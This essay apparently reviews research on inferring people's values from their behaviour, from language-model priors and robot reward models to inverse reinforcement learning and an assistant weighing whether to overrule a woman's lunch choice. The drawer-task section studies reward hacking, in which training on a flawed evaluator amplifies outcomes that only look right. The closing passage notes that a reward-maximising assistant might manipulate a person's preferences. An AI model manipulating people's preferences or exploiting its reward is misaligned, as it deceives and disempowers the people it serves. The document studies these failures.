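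The researchers tested nine models from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 families. On average, the models followed the value only 30 per cent of the time, ranging from 23 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini to 40 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Reasoning step by step lowered the average to 25 per cent, apparently because the reasoning was mostly about surface features. Explicit instructions to follow the value raised the average only to 33 per cent.

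The number of examples made almost no difference, which is what we should expect, because every example fits both explanations equally well, as with the woman's lunches. The benchmark therefore measures the models' prior, which on average favours the surface feature by 7 to 3.

This prior isn't obviously wrong. Somebody who always picks the formal assistant may just like formality, and the paper grants that predicting the value isn't always reasonable. Its human participants predicted the choice that fitted the user's value 91 per cent of the time, but they had been told what the user valued, so the result doesn't show what people would conclude from the examples alone.

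The result is also hard to reconcile with the work by Wojtowicz and colleagues, whose language model gave sensible reasons for a student's choice of university. Perhaps a model can list good reasons when asked but not use them when it only has to make a prediction. The nine models are old, and newer ones may do better, but an interpreter can't assume that a model will consider more than surface features. If the woman in the canteen always picked healthy dishes that happened to be green, a model with this prior might infer that she likes green food and recommend pistachio ice cream.

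### Scoring pictures and films

When a robot works from a camera, a vision model can provide the reward directly. Early systems such as RoboCLIP and VLM-RM, both from 2023, used models that had learned to match images or videos with text. Such a model turns what the camera records into one list of numbers and a sentence like "the drawer is open" into another, and the reward increases with the similarity between the lists. RoboCLIP can also compare a video of the robot with a video of a demonstration. This approach assumes that the robot has succeeded whenever it looks as if it has.

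Newer systems judge attempts in more detail. *RoboReward* (2026) presents a model that grades a whole attempt from 1 to 5. Robometer estimates the robot's progress and the probability that it has succeeded at each moment, and also picks the better of two attempts. Its developers collected more than a million robot recordings, including failures. GVL shuffles the frames of a video before a vision-language model estimates how complete the task is in each one, because the model could otherwise give later frames higher scores just for coming later.

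*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 such evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The videos include motions that achieve nothing, objects placed in the wrong spot, and successes the robot then undoes. The best evaluators were good at judging finished attempts. Given several attempts at the same task, they picked the most complete one in at least three quarters of cases, while picking at random would succeed in fewer than half.

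Their moment-by-moment scores were much worse. When elapsed time and the actual state of the task differed, most evaluators followed elapsed time more closely. One widely used measure checks whether scores rise over the course of successful films, so scores that simply rose steadily with time would get a perfect correlation of 1. RoboReward got 0.81 on this measure but detected only 4 per cent of the moments when a robot lost progress. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best overall score for detecting setbacks when it saw whole films, but it caught only about a quarter of them.

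Wrong placements were especially hard to detect. Unlike a dropped cup, a cup that a robot carefully sets down on the wrong shelf looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the instruction. None of the evaluators could report that the camera angle hid relevant information.

Other researchers have found similar errors. *RoboReward* reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model, gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air above. The same model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found that three leading evaluators gave more reward than human judges did to unsafe behaviour and to shortcuts that only superficially completed the task. Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which consist mainly of successes because researchers often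 discard recordings of failures. If so, the problem is similar to the one suggested earlier for text, where editing may remove the mistakes.

In a related diagnosis, *D&A* (2026) argues that vision-language models report nonexistent progress in failed attempts because they implicitly assume the robot will succeed. Having the model write a definition of complete success before scoring the video against it reduced the problem without further training. The written definition also lets a person check an assumption that was previously hidden, but the model must still connect the words to the right things in the video, which is Armstrong's caveat about words and things.

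### How training enlarges a small error

An evaluator that ranks finished attempts well can still be a poor training reward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Robometer's scores as the reward to train a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Before this training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2 per cent of attempts and wrongly opened the upper one in 14.1 per cent. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. When the reward was instead the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

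An engineer could easily miss this, because Robometer seemed accurate and the success rate went up. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85 per cent of the time. But in most failures the arm achieved very little, so they were easy to recognise. It scored successes above attempts that opened the wrong drawer only 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

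Luo and colleagues explain the result with the earlier formula for training a language model on ratings. The formula multiplies each outcome's share by exp(λ × score), where a larger λ means stronger optimisation, and then rescales the shares. Any outcome that scores better than its competitors becomes more common, whether or not anyone wanted it.

Suppose successes score 0.60 on average, attempts on the wrong drawer 0.65, and other failures 0.20. These scores are invented, but the starting shares of the three outcomes are close to the measured ones.

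| λ | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 2 | 27% | 24% | 49% |
| 10 | 41% | 56% | 3% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% | 0% |

The evaluator's error of 0.05 does little harm at first, because training mostly replaces feeble attempts with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Once the feeble attempts are gone, the error determines which of those two outcomes becomes more common. At λ = 100, it multiplies the odds of the wrong drawer over success by e⁵, or about 148. Luo and colleagues describe a single process in which success first rises alongside a growing failure and later collapses. Their training runs on the drawer task reached only the first stage.

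The effect also appeared on a physical arm. Over 120 attempts per version, the arm opened the wrong drawer 8.3 per cent of the time before training, 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer, and 10.0 per cent after training on the simulator's record. Training on RoboReward in simulation had a similar effect to training on Robometer.

The formula needs only attempts from before training, so it can also predict problems. In a second task, the arm had to stack a particular cube that sat next to a decoy. Luo and colleagues correctly predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement, but did not raise it in the other two.

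These results support Soares's point that errors in a value function can matter a great deal when a system maximises it, even if they hardly matter when someone consults it. The errors also tend to favour outcomes that look right, so a person checking the results may not notice the errors.

Luo and colleagues found a fix for the drawer problem. They rescored each attempt on images altered to put every object the instruction doesn't name back where it started. Opening the upper drawer then earns nothing, because the altered images show it closed. Training on these scores raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by only 1.9.

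But much like the marks in Masked IRL, the repair assumes that a person who gives an instruction cares only about the objects it names. If the arm knocked over a vase on its way to the drawer, the altered images would show the vase standing again, so the arm would presumably lose no reward, even though most people who ask for a drawer to be opened also want the vase left intact.

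## How an attribution of values could be checked

Luo and colleagues could tell that Robometer was rewarding the wrong drawer because the simulator recorded which drawer the arm had opened. Nobody has a similar record of what the woman in the canteen wants. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) considered asking real people for examples of their behaviour together with their reward functions, then testing whether a program could infer the reward functions from the behaviour. They simulated people instead, because the experimenters would have had to work out real people's reward functions themselves and could not have detected any mistakes from the experiment.

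One response is to treat a pretrained model as a useful but fallible source of assumptions and combine it with other sources that could correct it. Observing more of the woman's lunches can't correct it, because both readings of her behaviour predict those lunches equally well. Other kinds of evidence might, but each requires its own normative assumption.

### A few labelled examples

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for how many assumptions an interpreter needs. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples, such as a case of anchoring marked as a bias, and add a few general claims, such as that people are at least weakly rational. An algorithm forms rough categories of preference, belief and bias from these labels and claims, and can then use psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels as information about people's minds.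 Without the labels, it could treat all this writing as mere behaviour, as we might treat a dishonest politician's speech.

In the pessimistic scenario, a few labels are not enough because preferences and biases don't form separate groups. Armstrong thinks anchoring is formally very close to a taste, closer than it is to hindsight bias. The brain also reuses its parts, so moral ideas of purity draw on disgust. An algorithm trained on a few labelled examples would classify those correctly but make large errors elsewhere. More labels would help only a little, and more intelligence wouldn't help at all, since even a perfect learner fails if its examples don't determine the categories.

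Language models seem to be evidence for the optimistic scenario, because they need very little prompting to discuss motives much as people do. But Armstrong expects the failures to appear in cases that nobody has labelled, and people often can't tell a preference from a bias. Researchers could label some biases for a model and see whether it classifies unlabelled ones as people do. This would test whether the model can apply the categories to new cases, but the standard would still be human judgement.

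### Asking the person

An assistant could ask the woman whether she wants it to hold her to her order. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that people often don't demonstrate what they would like a machine to do, but that a well-chosen question can show which features of a choice matter to them.

Her answer will also depend on what she thinks the assistant can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an AI agent's capabilities significantly affected the preferences they stated. The woman may say yes if she expects a reminder but no if she expects the assistant to block her bank card at the till, even though she wants the same lunch either way.

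To learn from her answers, an interpreter therefore needs a model of how people turn wants into statements. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) studies whether researchers can influence people to state their preferences in the way a chosen model assumes. If they can, the model's assumption becomes more accurate, but someone still has to choose the model.

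Sammy Martin, a commenter on Armstrong's post, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same wants lie behind both but the biases differ, any mismatch between what people do and what they approve of must come from bias. For example, people discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences.

This reveals that there is a bias but not where it is. Let w be how much more the woman wants salad than cake, a the bias in her actions and b the bias in her approval. Suppose that at the counter she acts as if cake were better by 1, but says that salad is better by 1:

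w + a = −1 and w + b = 1.

Subtracting gives b − a = 2. She wants the salad (w = 1) if her approval is unbiased, and the cake (w = −1) if her actions are unbiased. To choose between these, the interpreter has to assume that one channel is more trustworthy. Martin accepted that some labels would still be necessary, but hoped that two channels would require fewer labels than one channel would.

The interpreter could also try to filter out insincere answers by training a system on statements people labelled as lies. *Normative assumptions* objects that the labels are themselves human statements. If one group labels what another group says, the system uses the first group's biases to judge the second group's.

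### Regret, emotions and life stories

Armstrong also proposes regret as a source, especially when people regret what they did and not just how it turned out. Someone who says "I knew it was wrong when I did it" is describing a lapse, whereas someone who regrets a losing bet may have made a good decision.

If the woman regrets the cake every afternoon, her regret is evidence that she wanted the salad. But by then she has had the pleasure of eating the cake and is no longer hungry. A fairer check would include days when the canteen runs out of cake and she has to eat the salad. She should feel relieved by the afternoon if she wanted the salad, but still deprived if she wanted the cake. The interpreter must still assume that her afternoon feelings reflect her values better than her feelings at noon.

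Emotions and personal stories also affect what people count as a mistake. *Normative assumptions* describes three versions of an experiment in which someone decides how much to pay for a product.

- The buyer hears a random number first, and a higher number leads to a higher offer.
- The seller insults or compliments the buyer, who offers more after a compliment.
- The seller does the same, but the buyer knows that everything will be broadcast to the world.

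The change in price could be the same in all three. Armstrong calls the first a bias and the last perfectly rational, and places the second in between. This is because people think random numbers have nothing to do with what they care about, but insults and public reputation do. A commenter pointed out that someone who enjoyed hearing random numbers might reasonably pay for the experience. We have to know what sort of thing people care about before we can call the change in price a mistake.

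Armstrong thinks people also make such judgements by telling stories about themselves with a few large themes and dismissing small, isolated preferences as quirks. If the woman is training for a marathon, the salad fits her story and the cake looks like a lapse. If she bakes at weekends and plans her holidays around pastry shops, the cake fits better. This assumes that isolated wants matter less, so it would discount a person's one small pleasure, such as a slice of cake at noon.

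He proposes choosing the important emotions and stories first, training an AI to recognise them, and only then letting it interpret people's answers and ask its own questions. He admits that the labels for the emotions are human answers too, but expects this order to be more stable than letting the AI define all the categories itself. A language model could probably do much of the recognising today.

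Someone still has to decide which answers take priority when they conflict. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, Armstrong later proposed collecting simple preferences, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. He would sort them by level and combine them from the top down. "I want to keep to my plans" is a preference about other preferences, so he would combine it before "I want that cake". The method would probably favour the salad, because it assumes that higher-level preferences have more authority.

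### Looking inside the head

A brain scan might show how the woman reaches her choices. It would support the cake reading if the process behind her choice of salad depended on who could see the order list, and the salad reading if that process depended on her thoughts about her health.

As with Alice's poker hand, the difficulty is knowing what the parts represent. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two short programs for Alice, and her goal seems obvious from variable names such as "card estimate", but a brain has no variable names. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, asked whether even a perfect model of the brain would help without a function to extract beliefs, preferences and biases from it. Suppose a wiring diagram has two boxes that feed into a third, which selects actions. We could label the first two "beliefs" and "preferences", or swap the labels, without changing the wiring.

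An interpreter can rule out some labellings by assuming, for example, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. But in the woman's case both processes are probably stable, so the scientist would still have to say which one expresses her values.

### Learning how a person goes wrong

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way in sufficiently similar environments. That assumption still allows the negated decomposition, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the interpreter already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

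When the rewards for some tasks are known, a neural network first learns from those tasks how the person turns rewards into actions. The program then keeps the network unchanged and searches for the rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behaviour in the remaining tasks.

Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated agents with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss was far larger than the gain from learning the biases. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine learning from data with what people already know about biases. Neural networks have improved since 2019, but the method still needs its assumptions.

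An interpreter could offer the woman £10 to leave a bowl of sweets untouched for an hour. Suppose 60 per cent of people who give in at the counter would take a sweet, but only 20 per cent of other people would. If she takes one, the odds on the salad reading rise from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1. The lunches can't provide this evidence, but the interpreter has to assume that she wanted the £10 more than the sweet, and that she resists sweets in the same way as cake. The interpreter should also test the other reading, for instance by paying her for honest answers that her colleagues will hear. If she gives up money to sound respectable, the odds should move towards the cake reading.

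Once an interpreter knows what kind of mistakes a person makes, those mistakes can help show what the person values. Chan and colleagues describe a driver about to merge into traffic. A driver who plans far ahead stays in her lane whether or not she likes speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't, so only the short-sighted driver's behaviour reveals her preference.

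Noisy rationality has a similar effect. Suppose one person values salad 1 unit more than cake and another values it 3 units more. If they never make mistakes, both choose salad every time. With β = 1, the first chooses it about 73 per cent of the time and the second about 95 per cent, so how often each person chooses cake shows how strongly they prefer salad.

Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. For seven of the eight, some degree of irrationality made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did, if the interpreter modelled the person correctly. But an interpreter who treated a systematically biased person as noisily rational could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior.

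This can happen because the standard score, the average of −log(probability given to the truth), heavily penalises confident errors. If the salad reading is right 80 per cent of the time, someone who gives it a probability of 80 per cent averages 0.50, while someone who overconfidently gives it 99 per cent averages 0.93, which is worse. Assuming the right type of bias, even without its exact strength, did better than assuming noisy rationality. But the woman's interpreters disagree about the type. One thinks she is weak at the counter, and the other thinks she is insincere when ordering.

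### Several imperfect demonstrators

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid specifying the type of bias. They require only an upper limit, ε, on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible score. A reward function stays in the running if every demonstrator k satisfies

best possible score − score of demonstrator k ≤ ε_k.

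Each new demonstrator can rule out more reward functions, and can never bring one back.

The following simplified example adds a friend who orders and eats salad every day. Each entry is the share of a person's choices that would be mistakes under a given reward function.

| Reward function | The woman (limit 0.5) | The friend (limit 0.25) | Still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants salad | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
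| Wants cake | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| Wants salad in the evening and cake at noon | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Values everything equally | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The woman's own choices don't rule out any reading here. A limit below 0.5 would exclude both familiar readings and leave the greedy one. The friend's choices rule out the cake reading only because the interpreter has assumed that the two women want the same thing and that the friend makes few mistakes. If both love cake and the friend is better at keeping up appearances, the limit of 0.25 is false, and the method would permanently exclude the correct reading.

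The last row is consistent with any behaviour, since no choice is a mistake if everything has the same value. Kim and colleagues deal with such cases by choosing the reward function under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy that is assumed to be worse. In the canteen, the baseline could be choosing at random.

Their main guarantee assumes that none of the declared limits excludes a correct reward function. If some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their limits are small, the optimal behaviour is nearly optimal under every reward function the limits don't exclude. A second guarantee holds even if no demonstrator is good, as long as the demonstrators together expose the faults in every seriously wrong reward function.

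To test this, Kim and colleagues built a simulated grid with 20 shortcuts, in which each demonstrator knew only one. Under the reward inferred by the new method, the shortfall of the truly optimal behaviour fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. Under a standard method based on noisy rationality, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one arithmetic tool. The new method's reward was higher for the correct answer than for a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for the standard method.

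This result is encouraging for combining people with different weaknesses. But the mistakes in both tests came from missing knowledge, and the researchers knew the task. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while watching how well the system performs, but the woman's interpreter has no measure of performance.

### Inferring values from other values

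de Font-Reaulx argues that people's values have a rational structure that an interpreter can use. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values, such as health. Similarly, if Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine helps, she probably wants the vaccine.

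His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is the value of the outcome for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes to the expected value of another outcome x, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose the woman values feeling well in the afternoon at 10. If she thinks her chance of this is 90 per cent after salad and 50 per cent after cake, choosing the salad has an impact of 9 − 5 = 4. If the cake is worth 3 more than the salad as a pleasure, she values the salad more overall. But if she thinks the cake would leave her with a 70 per cent chance, the impact is only 2 and she values the cake more.

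The interpreter can therefore learn something by asking what she believes about cake and afternoons, which may be less embarrassing for her than being asked what she wants. A language model could suggest which other values are relevant. But the calculation starts from the values of 10 and 3, which must come from her behaviour, her answers or the model's prior. It also assumes that she has combined her values sensibly, which isn't true of a woman who cares about her health but never thinks of it at lunch.

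The approach also leaves open what an AI should do when someone's values depend on false beliefs. In de Font-Reaulx's example, someone values smoking only because they wrongly believe it is almost harmless. He asks whether an AI should help this person smoke or serve the preference they would have if they knew the truth, and leaves the question to engineers and philosophers.

### Acting at 4 to 1

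Some of these checks can distinguish between the two readings of the woman's lunch if the interpreter accepts their assumptions. The days without cake and the bowl of sweets are probably the best checks, because the readings predict different results and the woman can't easily guess which result would look respectable. Comparing language models provides weaker evidence, since their errors may have the same source, but their disagreements can show which questions are worth asking.

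The interpreter shouldn't count the results as independent, because they may share an error. If the woman's answer to a question and her later expression of regret both come from a wish to sound respectable, the regret adds almost no evidence about her values.

While the odds remain at 4 to 1 that she wants the salad, the assistant has little reason to overrule her. On the earlier scoring, overruling her is worth 2 if she wants the salad and −6 if she wants the cake, so the expected gain over leaving her alone is only 0.4.

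The assistant does better by asking first. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that she agrees to be held to her order if she wants the salad, and a 40 per cent chance if she wants the cake but feels embarrassed. If she agrees, the probability that she wants the salad rises to 90 per cent, and the assistant can go ahead. If she refuses, it falls to 40 per cent, and the assistant should leave her alone. The expected score with asking is 0.72 × 2 − 0.08 × 6 = 0.96, more than twice the score without asking. The gain disappears if she is as likely to agree when she wants the cake as when she wants the salad.

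The assistant can also offer help that she can easily undo, such as having the salad ready by the door so that she doesn't have to pass the cakes. If this scores 1 when she wants the salad and −0.5 when she wants the cake, its expected score is 0.7 even if the assistant doesn't ask her first. Her response is also evidence of what she wants. Choosing in private to avoid the cakes is like Beth's detour around the doughnut shop, but if she only leaves the arrangement in place for months, she may be doing so out of habit.

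Being uncertain about her values won't by itself make an assistant cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system maximising expected reward may have a reason to change a person's preferences, even if it thinks the new ones are very unlikely to count as the person's real preferences. It can choose new preferences that are extremely easy to satisfy and barely interfere with the old ones. For example, an assistant might persuade the woman to take intense delight in tap water while still arranging her salads. They say their formalism doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination. Under their definition, even failing to make an irrational person fully rational counts as overriding that person's reward function, so leaving someone alone isn't neutral.

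The assistant therefore needs a separate rule against changing what she wants without her agreement, and probably one that lets her make some mistakes. These rules are also normative assumptions, but people can state them openly and argue about them. If she asks for the salad every evening and asks to cancel it every noon, the assistant could show her both requests at some other time and let her choose between them. This assumes that her choice at that time has more authority than either request. If she doesn't want to choose, the assistant should not interfere with her lunch.
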